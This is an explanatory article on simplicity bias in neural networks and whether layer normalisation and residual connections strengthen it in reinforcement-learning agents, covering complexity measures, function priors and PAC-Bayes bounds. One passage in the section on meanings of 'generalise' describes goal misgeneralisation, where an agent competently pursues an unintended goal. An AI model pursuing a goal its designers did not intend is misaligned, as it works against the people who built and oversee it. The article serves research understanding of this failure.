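# Simplicity bias in neural networks and whether the architecture of reinforcement learning agents strengthens it

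## What simplicity bias is and what a reinforcement learning agent has to learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn a simpler function when more complex ones would fit its data equally well. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, such as a label for every image of a certain size. The function a network computes depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. Modern networks have so many parameters that many different settings fit these examples perfectly, but the resulting functions give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions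 over the others.

Researchers developed the idea of simplicity bias in supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. More recently, some have also used it to explain the performance of reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2024) builds an agent's networks around two common components, layer normalisation and residual connections, and attributes the resulting gains to a stronger simplicity bias. Judging that claim requires defining "simple", describing what an agent has to fit, and using the word "generalise" carefully.

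### Why networks that can memorise still generalise

Classical statistical learning theory explains why a learner predicts well on new examples by limits on what the learner can fit. It measures these limits by the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low and there are enough training examples, the error on them is probably close to the error on new examples from the same source. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labels.

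Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this account fits neural networks badly. They replaced the true labels in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. When trained the same way on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but scored 85.75% on the test images. A plainer network with three hidden layers showed the same pattern, scoring 52.39% on the test images after training on true labels and 10.48% after training on random ones.

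Gradient descent can fit random labels, which is evidence against defending the classical account by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the network could express, so that its capacity in practice is low. Explicit regularisation (any device that deliberately gives up some fit for a less flexible solution) is not the main reason the network generalises. The network reached the 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation, and using both raised it only to 89.05%.

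So a network trained on the true labels could have learned a function that is right on every training image and arbitrary everywhere else, but it did not. Many such functions exist. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which memorise the same random labels agree on the training examples but still differ substantially on unseen inputs. There is also direct evidence that networks learn real data differently from noise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports the results of training a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starts. With real data, some examples were reliably easy across the starts, as one would expect if the network learns patterns that many examples share. Random data had no comparable set of easy examples.

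In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction bias, which rules out some functions entirely, from a preference bias, which favours some of the available functions over others. Networks that can fit random labels have hardly any restriction bias, so a preference bias has to explain why they generalise. The usual proposal is a preference for simple functions.

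Sterkenburg and his co-authors think this proposal lacks theoretical support. They know of no theorem that connects generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function, as the classical theorems connect it to the capacity of a whole class of functions. They also point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The family of sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ looks simple because it has a single parameter, but its capacity is infinite by the standard measure. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only where the target is simple in the same sense. That is an assumption about the problem, and it may hold for photographs but fail for other data.

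### Three measures of simplicity

The most general notion of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. No procedure can compute it for every object, so researchers use stand-ins. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) used three, each calculated from a network's outputs on a regular grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs and one output, these outputs form something like a greyscale image.

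Compressibility is the closest of the three measures to Kolmogorov complexity. A Lempel-Ziv compressor, the kind used in common file formats, builds a dictionary of the patterns in the sequence of outputs, and a repetitive sequence needs only a small dictionary. The polynomial-order measure represents the function as a weighted sum of fixed polynomials, starting with a constant and a straight line, and calculates how much of the weight is on the higher orders. The Fourier-frequency measure uses waves instead of polynomials. A function that varies slowly across its inputs consists mostly of low-frequency waves, while one with abrupt or intricate changes also needs high-frequency waves. Teney and colleagues found that the three measures correlated closely in their tests, but they also noticed that networks with different components produced visibly different patterns that none of the measures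 captured.

Work on agents has relied on the Fourier version. Write $|\tilde f(k)|$ for the size of the coefficient at frequency $k$, meaning how much of that wave the function contains. The Fourier complexity is then the average frequency, weighted by those sizes:

$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,|\tilde f(k)|}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} |\tilde f(k)|}$$

Here are two invented functions with five frequencies each.

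| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | c | 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Jagged function | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.38 | 0.42 |

For the smooth function, the numerator is 0 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 15 and the denominator is 16, so $c$ is 15/16. For the jagged function, the numerator is 38 and the denominator is 16, so $c$ is 38/16. Multiplying either function by a constant doesn't change its $c$, because the constant cancels.

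Adding a constant to a function can change $c$ without changing the function's shape. It changes only the coefficient at $k=0$, which is the function's average level. If that coefficient in the smooth function rises from 8 to 24, $c$ drops from 0.94 to 0.47. Teney and colleagues print the formula with both sums starting at $k=1$, which removes this effect, while Lee and colleagues print it with the sums starting at $k=0$. Both groups may still have computed $c$ the same way, since Lee and colleagues ran the *Neural Redshift* code.

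Lee and colleagues turn complexity into a simplicity score for an architecture, the layout of a network before anyone has fixed its parameters. They would ideally train the architecture many times and average $1/c$ over the functions it ends with. In reinforcement learning they consider this impractical, because the data keep changing during training and the end point is erratic. They measure untrained networks instead:

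$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{c(f_{\theta_i})}$$

where each $\theta_i$ is a fresh random draw of the parameters. They used $N = 100$ draws and a grid of 300 by 300 points, with each of the two inputs running from −100 to 100. (Teney and colleagues kept their inputs between −1 and 1.) Since the score averages the inverses, very simple functions pull it up more than complex ones pull it down. An architecture that produced the two functions in the table equally often would score 0.74, whereas the inverse of its average complexity is 0.60.

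Earlier work found that a network's complexity at initialisation correlates with the complexity of what it learns, which justifies using the first as a proxy for the second. The score doesn't measure training itself, so it misses effects such as spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency parts of a target earlier than high-frequency parts.

### What an agent learns from

A standard test problem for agents is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run as far as it can in a limited time. At each step the agent receives a state (joint angles, speeds and so on), chooses an action (how hard to drive each joint), and gets a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its objective is the return, the total of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

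$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) set out the recursion that makes this tractable. The return expected from a state equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the return expected from the next state. The agent can therefore learn from a single step without waiting for the run to end.

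Many agents for such tasks use two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm in the main *SimBa* experiments, is one example. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes an agent that alternates between acting and learning. As it acts, it stores each step's state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$ in a replay buffer. It learns by drawing random batches of these steps from the buffer and updating both networks on them.

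The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which means that its targets come partly from its own estimates. In the form that *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) gives for SAC, the target for one record is

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\right)$$

and the training step reduces $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. Here $a'$ is an action that the current actor proposes for the next state, and $\pi(a'\mid s')$ is the probability it gives to that action. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. $\bar Q$ is a lagging copy of the critic, with parameters equal to a moving average of the critic's recent ones. The lag is there for stability: *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that learning from one's own estimates in this way is prone to instability and passes news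 of a reward backwards only slowly. The actor's own training step then raises the probability of actions to which the critic gives high values.

In reinforcement learning, the training data change over time and depend on the agent's own behaviour, whereas an image classifier trains on a fixed dataset such as CIFAR10. A Half-Cheetah agent that moves badly fills its buffer with records of falling over, and it collects records of fast running only once it can run. A network that learns faster therefore also trains on different data, which makes it hard to tell how much of a later advantage comes from the network's bias and how much from the better data.

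The labels also change during training. Suppose a record has $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, ignoring the bonus. If the lagging critic values the next step at 50, the target is 50.5. Thousands of updates later, it may value the same step at 60, which makes the target 60.4 even though the robot and the record haven't changed. The definition of simplicity bias above applies to functions that fit the same data equally well, but a critic never has one fixed set of data to fit.

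The current actor chooses the action $a'$ used in the target, and the agent may never have tried that action in the state $s'$. If it hasn't, the critic estimates the action's value by generalizing from other records, and that estimate enters the target for $s$. The critic's inductive bias therefore affects the targets it trains on as well as its outputs on new inputs.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

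In supervised learning, generalisation nearly always means accuracy on held-out examples from the same source. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this definition does not fit reinforcement learning well, because the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines its training data. Withholding part of that data would test how well the agent uses data, but not how well it gathers it. Writers on agents use "generalisation" in three senses.

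**Other states of the same task.** The agent has learned from the states in its buffer and has to act well in other states of the same problem. Every successful agent does this to some extent, because continuous states such as joint angles practically never repeat exactly. But this ability may not extend far beyond the states it learned from. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Amidar, an arcade game in which the player earns reward by travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time. They then started the agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in. Although the agent had less left to do, it collected only about a tenth of its former reward. Witty and colleagues call this starting state unreachable because no sequence of moves leads to it, which makes the example a borderline case between this sense and the next.

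**Unseen environments.** Here the environment differs between training and testing. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term zero-shot generalisation for this case, provided that the agent gets no further training after the change. Their main illustration is Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The generalisation gap is the agent's return in the training environments minus its return in unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues advise reading the gap together with the test return, since an agent that acts at random in both places has a gap of zero. They also observe that much research tests agents on exactly the environment they trained in, and a high score there is not direct evidence of how an agent would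 perform in new environments.

The two senses are connected. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent which trains on more of the states it can reach is less likely to rely on accidental correlations, such as a background colour that happens to go with the right move, and so is more likely to perform well with backgrounds it has never seen. If so, an architecture could improve performance in new environments just by helping the agent explore, without changing which functions it favours.

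**The intended goal.** An agent can also carry its skills into a new environment and use them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. This can happen when some feature correlates with the reward throughout training but not later, because the training rewards fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes failures caused by plain incompetence.

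A fall in return doesn't show which of these failures has occurred, because an agent that moves clumsily through a new level may score the same as one that efficiently collects the wrong objects. The two failures can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a mistaken model of the reward. Improving its model of the surroundings would make it less clumsy but also better at pursuing the wrong goal. Simplicity bias could in principle lead an agent toward either the right goal or a wrong one, since the simplest rule that fits the training rewards may or may not be the one the designers intended.

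### Layer normalisation and residual connections

The basic network in this literature is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each hidden layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of biases $b$, and passes every entry through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Layer normalisation and residual connections are small changes to this computation.

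Layer normalisation rescales a layer's numbers to zero mean and unit variance, separately for each input:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\mathrm{std}(x)}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\mathrm{std}(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the entries of $x$. Teney and colleagues place it just before the nonlinear function, so that a layer computes $\phi(\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b))$. Suppose that $Wx+b$ comes to (2, 4, 6, 8). The mean is 5, the standard deviation is 2.24, and the normalised list is (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Multiply all the weights and biases of the layer by ten, and $Wx+b$ becomes (20, 40, 60, 80), which normalises to the same list. The overall size of the weights in that layer no longer affects what comes out, even if it grows during training. Most versions then apply a learned scale and offset, which start at one and zero, and through these the network can bring some of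 the size back.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, block number $l$ computes

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x^{l}))$$

so the MLP inside the block has to learn only a correction to $x^l$. If the correction is zero, the block passes its input on unchanged. Written out over a whole stack of blocks, the final list is the first list plus the sum of all the corrections, which leaves a direct linear path from one end of the stack to the other. An ordinary MLP has no such path, since everything must go through every nonlinear function in turn.

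The normalisation in this formula acts only on the copy of $x^l$ that enters the MLP, so the running sum can grow from block to block. Lee and colleagues therefore apply layer normalisation again after the last block, before the linear layer that produces the actor's action or the critic's value.

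## The view that the architecture supplies the bias

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could have fitted the photographs with any of an enormous number of functions. One explanation for why they learned functions that generalise is that training is unlikely to reach most of the others. If nearly all parameter settings compute simple functions, almost any procedure that finds a setting without training errors will find a simple function. On this view, the bias exists before training starts, and gradient descent is just a fast way to search. Ard Louis's group at Oxford argued for this view theoretically, mostly using small networks with yes-or-no outputs. Teney and colleagues then examined which components of a network produce the bias.

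### A prior over functions

The argument starts from the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the parameters to the function that the network computes with it. Many settings lead to the same function. If someone draws the parameters $\Theta$ at random from a distribution $P_{\text{par}}$, each function $f$ turns up with some probability:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\Theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\, d\Theta$$

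The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the network $\mathcal{N}$ with parameters $\Theta$ computes $f$, and 0 otherwise. $P(f)$ is the prior over functions, fixed before the network sees any data.

Louis's group mainly studied a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ such strings, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If randomly sampled parameters were equally likely to produce any of these functions, we would not expect to see the same function twice.

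Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled up to $10^{10}$ parameter settings of a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Some functions appeared repeatedly. When ranked by frequency, the functions had probabilities that followed Zipf's law, $P(r) = 1/(r \ln 2^{128})$ for the function of rank $r$, with nothing fitted to the data. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, compared with $3 \times 10^{-39}$ if all functions were equally likely. The law implies that probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of $10^{10}$ can show only the top ten or so orders, and the rest is extrapolation. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning that their lists of 128 output digits compress well.

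Algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that a short program can describe the map itself. For a neural network it can, because the program needs only the layout and the distribution of the parameters, not the value of any particular parameter. From that program one can in principle calculate how probable each function is, and then assign code words to the functions, with short ones for the probable functions, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A standard construction gives $f$ a code word of about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits. The code word and the description of the map together specify $f$ completely, so the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ cannot be much more than their combined length:

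$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c$$

Here $c$ is roughly the length of the description of the map. Rearranging gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$. A function that half of all settings compute has a code word of one bit, so it can hardly be more complex than the map. Since nobody can compute $K$, Louis and his collaborators use a version with a computable stand-in $\tilde K$, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity:

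$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. Each additional unit of complexity reduces the upper bound on the probability by the same factor.

The upper bound doesn't establish that there is any bias, since a map that produced all $2^{128}$ functions equally often would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory implies only that if a simple map is biased, its probable outputs are simple. Their evidence that neural networks are biased comes from sampling them. They add that the same bound predicts the behaviour of quite different maps, such as the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes, and that outputs drawn at random usually lie close to the bound.

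*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier proof that the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, also has a simplicity bias. Without a bias term, a randomly drawn perceptron is as likely to output 1 on a few of the Boolean inputs as on half of them. Because far fewer functions have lopsided outputs than balanced ones, each lopsided function is much more likely, and lopsided functions are simple. The earlier work also proved that this preference for lopsided functions grows stronger with each layer added to an infinitely wide ReLU network.

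### From the prior to a bound on error

PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for learners with a prior, puts a number on how much a prior helps when it matches the target. Let $U$ be the set of functions that fit all $m$ training examples, and let $P(U)$ be their total prior probability, which is the chance that a random setting of the parameters fits every example. Take a learner that chooses a function from $U$ with probability proportional to the prior, and call the resulting distribution $Q^*$. The version of the theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use concerns this learner's expected error $\epsilon(Q^*)$ on new examples from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

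$$\epsilon(Q^*) \le 1 - e^{-B}, \quad \text{where } B = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta) - \ln P(U)}{m-1}$$

The number of parameters appears nowhere in this formula. What matters is how much of the prior agrees with the training labels.

This example shows how much bias a useful guarantee requires. With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and no bias, every labelling has probability $2^{-10000}$, or about $10^{-3010}$. For $\delta = 0.01$, $B$ is then 0.695, which allows an error of 0.50, the same as guessing. To guarantee an error below 0.134, the prior has to give the true labelling a probability of about $10^{-618}$, which is more than $10^{2390}$ times larger than without bias.

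Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained the bound of 0.134 for a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They divided the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five and trained on 10,000 images. They could not measure $P(U)$ by sampling, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a randomly drawn network in the limit of infinite width.

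| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bounds are loose, and the one for the fully connected network on CIFAR10 is higher than the error rate of a coin toss. But they rank the three datasets correctly by difficulty, and they rise with the real error as more of the training labels are random, which capacity bounds cannot do. They are less informative about the choice of architecture. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the two networks perform equally well but their bounds differ.

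The theorem also applies to a learner that samples from the prior, which is not how networks are trained. To apply the bound to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that it samples roughly evenly from the region of parameter space with no training errors. They tested this assumption on the seven-input problem with two variants of SGD and found that each function turned up about as often as the Gaussian process predicted, with some scatter. They could not test plain SGD because it never reached zero error on this task. Louis (2024) recounts a conjecture that if the prior varies over dozens of orders of magnitude, an optimiser that favours some functions a hundredfold would barely change which ones it finds.

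### Varying the bias

All of this could also be true if networks had a simplicity bias but generalised because of some other property. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in most networks, because changing the initial weights barely changes the bias. In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

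A deep tanh network has two regimes, depending on the spread $\sigma_w$ of its random weights. In the ordered regime, with small weights, two different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, with large weights, even similar inputs drift apart until their outputs are unrelated. Mingard and colleagues show that the prior over functions is uniform in the limit of infinite depth and very large weights. Raising $\sigma_w$ therefore weakens the bias without changing the network's layout.

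The experiment again used seven Boolean inputs, with a network of ten hidden layers of 40 units. Each run trained the network on 64 of the 128 rows until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. There were 1,000 runs for each target, each from a random start. About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 training rows perfectly. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the network generalised well on simple targets, and the function it found most often was usually simpler than the target. With $\sigma_w = 8$, it did significantly worse on simple targets and usually settled on functions more complex than the target. Both settings did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

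The network with $\sigma_w = 8$ fails even though it is still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. But complex functions are so much more numerous that a simple outcome can still be unlikely. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total for each level grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so functions of complexity 100 are together about 260,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

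In the measured priors, the probability of drawing a function of complexity $K$ was nearly the same for all $K$ when $\sigma_w = 1$, and almost all of it lay at high complexity when $\sigma_w = 8$. In this system, the simplicity bias at $\sigma_w = 1$ is therefore just about strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, but not to make most random networks simple. The training data can then determine whether the network learns a simple or a complex function.

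How the data do so is a matter of Bayes' rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For $m = 64$, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs survives about once in 850 training sets, and one that is wrong on half of them practically never does. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and multiplied this likelihood by the prior:

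$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\left\langle (1-\epsilon_G(K))^m \right\rangle_l$$

$S$ is the training set, and the brackets denote an average over the $l$ most accurate functions at each complexity $K$, with $l = 5$ in the main results. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on gradient descent. They compared the prediction with the functions that trained networks reached, over 1,000 starts and training sets, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The predicted and observed distributions of complexity were close for both values of $\sigma_w$, and changing $l$ to 1 or 50 made little difference.

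In another test in the same study, the researchers trained on 100 rows and excluded every function above a certain complexity. The unbiased learner's errors rose steadily as the researchers raised the limit. For the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, errors hardly rose once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network so rarely chose the newly allowed complex functions.

With images there are too many functions to do the full calculation, but the pattern looks the same. Networks with 200 units per layer made more errors on MNIST and CIFAR10 as $\sigma_w$ and depth increased, and random draws from them gave more complex functions. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the more strongly biased network.

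These experiments come closer than the earlier ones to showing that the bias causes the generalisation. They also show that "architecture" is an imprecise term for the source of the bias, because the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$ have the same layout and differ only in the distribution of their initial weights. The distinction matters less for ReLU networks, because their prior barely changes with $\sigma_w$.

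### What each component does

Louis's group asks why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, which Mingard and colleagues call the first-order question. The group does not address the second-order question of why one working network does better than another. The claim about layer normalisation and residual connections in agents concerns this second question. Teney and colleagues come closer to addressing it because they compared components directly.

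They drew weights from the uniform range in common use at the start of training, multiplied by a factor that made them larger or smaller, and evaluated each network on a grid of 64 by 64 points. Other distributions of weights gave similar results. Practically every ReLU network they drew was simple. The other architectures varied widely:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of a random network |
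|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smooth relatives of the ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Among the lowest levels for every activation, at any depth |
| Multiplicative gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |
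| Width | None |
| Size of the biases | None |

The ReLU is stable because making its input ten times larger only makes its output ten times larger. The kink stays where it was, and the complexity measures do not depend on scale. A sine unit with weights ten times larger goes through ten times as many waves over the same range of inputs, and a tanh unit becomes steeper as its weights grow, until it is almost a step. Stacking sine or tanh units compounds these effects, which is why depth matters for them.

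Teney and colleagues argue that width has no effect on the simplicity bias because the contributions of the units in a layer average out. Extra units let a network learn to represent more functions, but they don't increase the complexity of the function it typically computes with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected something similar because their bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters. If both are right, a designer can make a network wider without weakening its bias.

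Gating multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a parallel layer computes from the same input. Teney and colleagues connect the rise in complexity to earlier findings that multiplication inside a network makes high frequencies easier to learn. A possible reason is that multiplying two waves can produce a higher frequency than either contains. For example, the product of waves with frequencies 3 and 5 is a mixture of waves with frequencies 2 and 8.

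In a plain tanh network, each layer applies a nonlinear transformation to the previous layer's output, and the effects accumulate. Residual connections provide a direct path that avoids much of this accumulation. The researchers found that these connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels they observed, regardless of the activation function.

Layer normalisation cancels the overall size of a layer's weights, so large weights can no longer push a tanh or sine network towards complex functions. The learned scale can still do so, but it is one adjustable number, whereas a whole matrix of weights had the same effect before. *Neural Redshift* lists layer normalisation among the components that lower complexity, but this mechanism supports only the narrower claim that it protects against large weights. The complexity of a ReLU network doesn't depend much on the size of its weights,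 so on this account layer normalisation should add less simplicity to a ReLU network than to a tanh one.

### From random networks to trained ones

The complexity of random networks matters only if it carries over to trained ones, and Teney and colleagues propose that it does. In their account, each architecture has a preferred complexity $c$, which almost every random draw of its weights shares, and training leads to a complexity $g(c)$, where $g$ is an unknown increasing function. One can then predict which of two architectures will learn the more complex function, but not how complex either function will be. They also propose that an architecture generalises best when $g(c)$ is close to the complexity of the target function, so a stronger simplicity bias can make generalisation worse.

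They tested this with modulo addition. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether the remainder when their sum is divided by $M$ falls roughly in the lower or upper half of the possible values. As the sum increases, the label switches back and forth, more often when $M$ is smaller. They used $M$ values of 10, 7 and 4.

A ReLU network solved only the version with $M = 10$. On the others it fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. The researchers also trained networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, multiplying the input to each activation by a constant to raise the preferred complexity without changing the weights. With the right constant, some of these networks solved all three versions. For Gaussian activations, the best constant grew as $M$ fell, as the proposal predicts.

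Some activation functions failed whatever the value of the constant, so matching the complexity isn't enough. Two architectures with the same complexity score can suit different tasks. The same researchers found that an intermediate level of complexity worked best on images that offered both a colour and a digit as clues to the label.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one unit for each frequency, and it learns only the size and phase of each wave. When these are set at random, the network's functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but they found it practically useless because it doesn't generalise. This is probably their best evidence that gradient descent isn't sufficient by itself, since any preference it has didn't make this network generalise. Gradient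 descent may still contribute to the bias in ordinary networks.

In a related result that uses no gradients, Chiang and colleagues found that networks with randomly drawn weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. According to Teney and colleagues, this still holds when the loss function is changed, but not when the sine network replaces the ordinary one. Whether random search finds good solutions therefore depends on whether the prior favours them.

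### Random transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain several of these components. Layer normalisation and residual connections lower complexity, while attention should raise it because it multiplies internal values together. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models with random weights already prefer low-complexity sequences. Teney and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and then varied its parts.

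They gave an untrained GPT-2 one random token (a word or a piece of a word), let it produce 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token, and compressed the sequence to measure its complexity. They averaged the results over 1,000 sequences, with new random weights for each. The standard version produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing its GELU activations with ReLUs made them simpler, while SELU, tanh or sine made them more complex. Increasing the scale factor in the layer normalisation also raised complexity, and adding layers magnified the differences between activations.

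These changes go in the same direction as the results for small networks, which suggests that transformers get their bias from the same parts. However, the measurement here is of the complexity of a text that the network wrote, not of the function from inputs to outputs. Always choosing the most probable token can also easily lead a model into a loop, and repetitive text compresses very well. Since every version wrote its text in the same way, the comparisons between versions are more informative than the simplicity of the standard version's text.

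### Objections and replies

The scale of the Boolean experiments drew the sharpest criticism. In the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 article, a reviewer objected that nobody uses a network with ten layers of 40 units on seven Boolean inputs, and that the image experiments were too preliminary to support the claims. Louis's group replied that physicists study magnetism with the Ising model because it is drastically simplified but keeps the phenomenon. Their small network can compute all $2^{128}$ functions and can overfit badly, so the full puzzle remains. The reviewer was not persuaded, and the group then added a test with 128 Boolean inputs. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and a network with slightly larger initial weights did not generalise at all.

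The reply works for the question the group set itself. Agents expose a further gap, because a critic takes many continuous inputs and outputs a continuous value. Mingard and colleagues restrict their method to discrete functions and leave continuous ones to later research. Teney and colleagues study continuous outputs, but they calculate Fourier complexity only for networks with two inputs, because the grid grows too fast as inputs are added. With 64 points per input, two inputs need 4,096 evaluations and ten need about $10^{18}$.

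Another reviewer asked whether the puzzle was still open. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, an older and better understood family of learners, and theorists can calculate how well those generalise from how closely the kernel's preferred functions match the target. The group answered in the *Peer Review File* that such calculations give the size of the error once the match is known, but don't explain why networks and real data should match. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication. The article had first shown the agreement between predicted and observed complexities only as overlapping histograms. A third reviewer twice requested a statistical test of that agreement, and the group added several.

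The choice of complexity measure is a more serious concern. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that in the Boolean system, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for a function and with how often its output changes when an input changes. Mingard and colleagues take this to mean that their results don't depend on the measure, but they know of no such comparison for MNIST or CIFAR10.

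The measures give different results for some functions. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes one line to program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But its output flips whenever any single input flips, which makes it about as jagged as a function can be. Mingard and colleagues report that networks can do worse than chance on parity, although it would be easy for them if they were biased towards short programs as such. The ReLU network also failed on modulo addition, another short program with a jagged output. These results are consistent with the coding bound, which limits how probable complex functions can be but does not require every simple function to be probable. Ordinary networks seem to be biased towards functions that change little between neighbouring inputs, many of which also have short programs.

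Neither group claims that the prior explains everything. Valle Pérez and colleagues say their approach cannot yet account for the tricks practitioners use to improve generalisation, most of which add a few percentage points of accuracy. Mingard and colleagues expect SGD to add useful biases of its own by learning new internal features of the data, which infinitely wide networks in the Gaussian-process limit cannot do. Teney and colleagues point out that gradient descent can reach complex functions even where they occupy very little of the parameter space. They don't know whether these functions occupy isolated points or connected regions that training could move through.

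## The view that training supplies the bias

The rival view is that the simplicity bias comes mostly from gradient descent. Randomly chosen parameters almost never classify thousands of photographs correctly, so training has to move the parameters far from their initial values, and some solutions are easier to reach than others. Theorists have derived several of the resulting biases exactly, mostly for simplified networks. Experimenters have tried to measure how much generalisation remains when another method replaces gradient descent.

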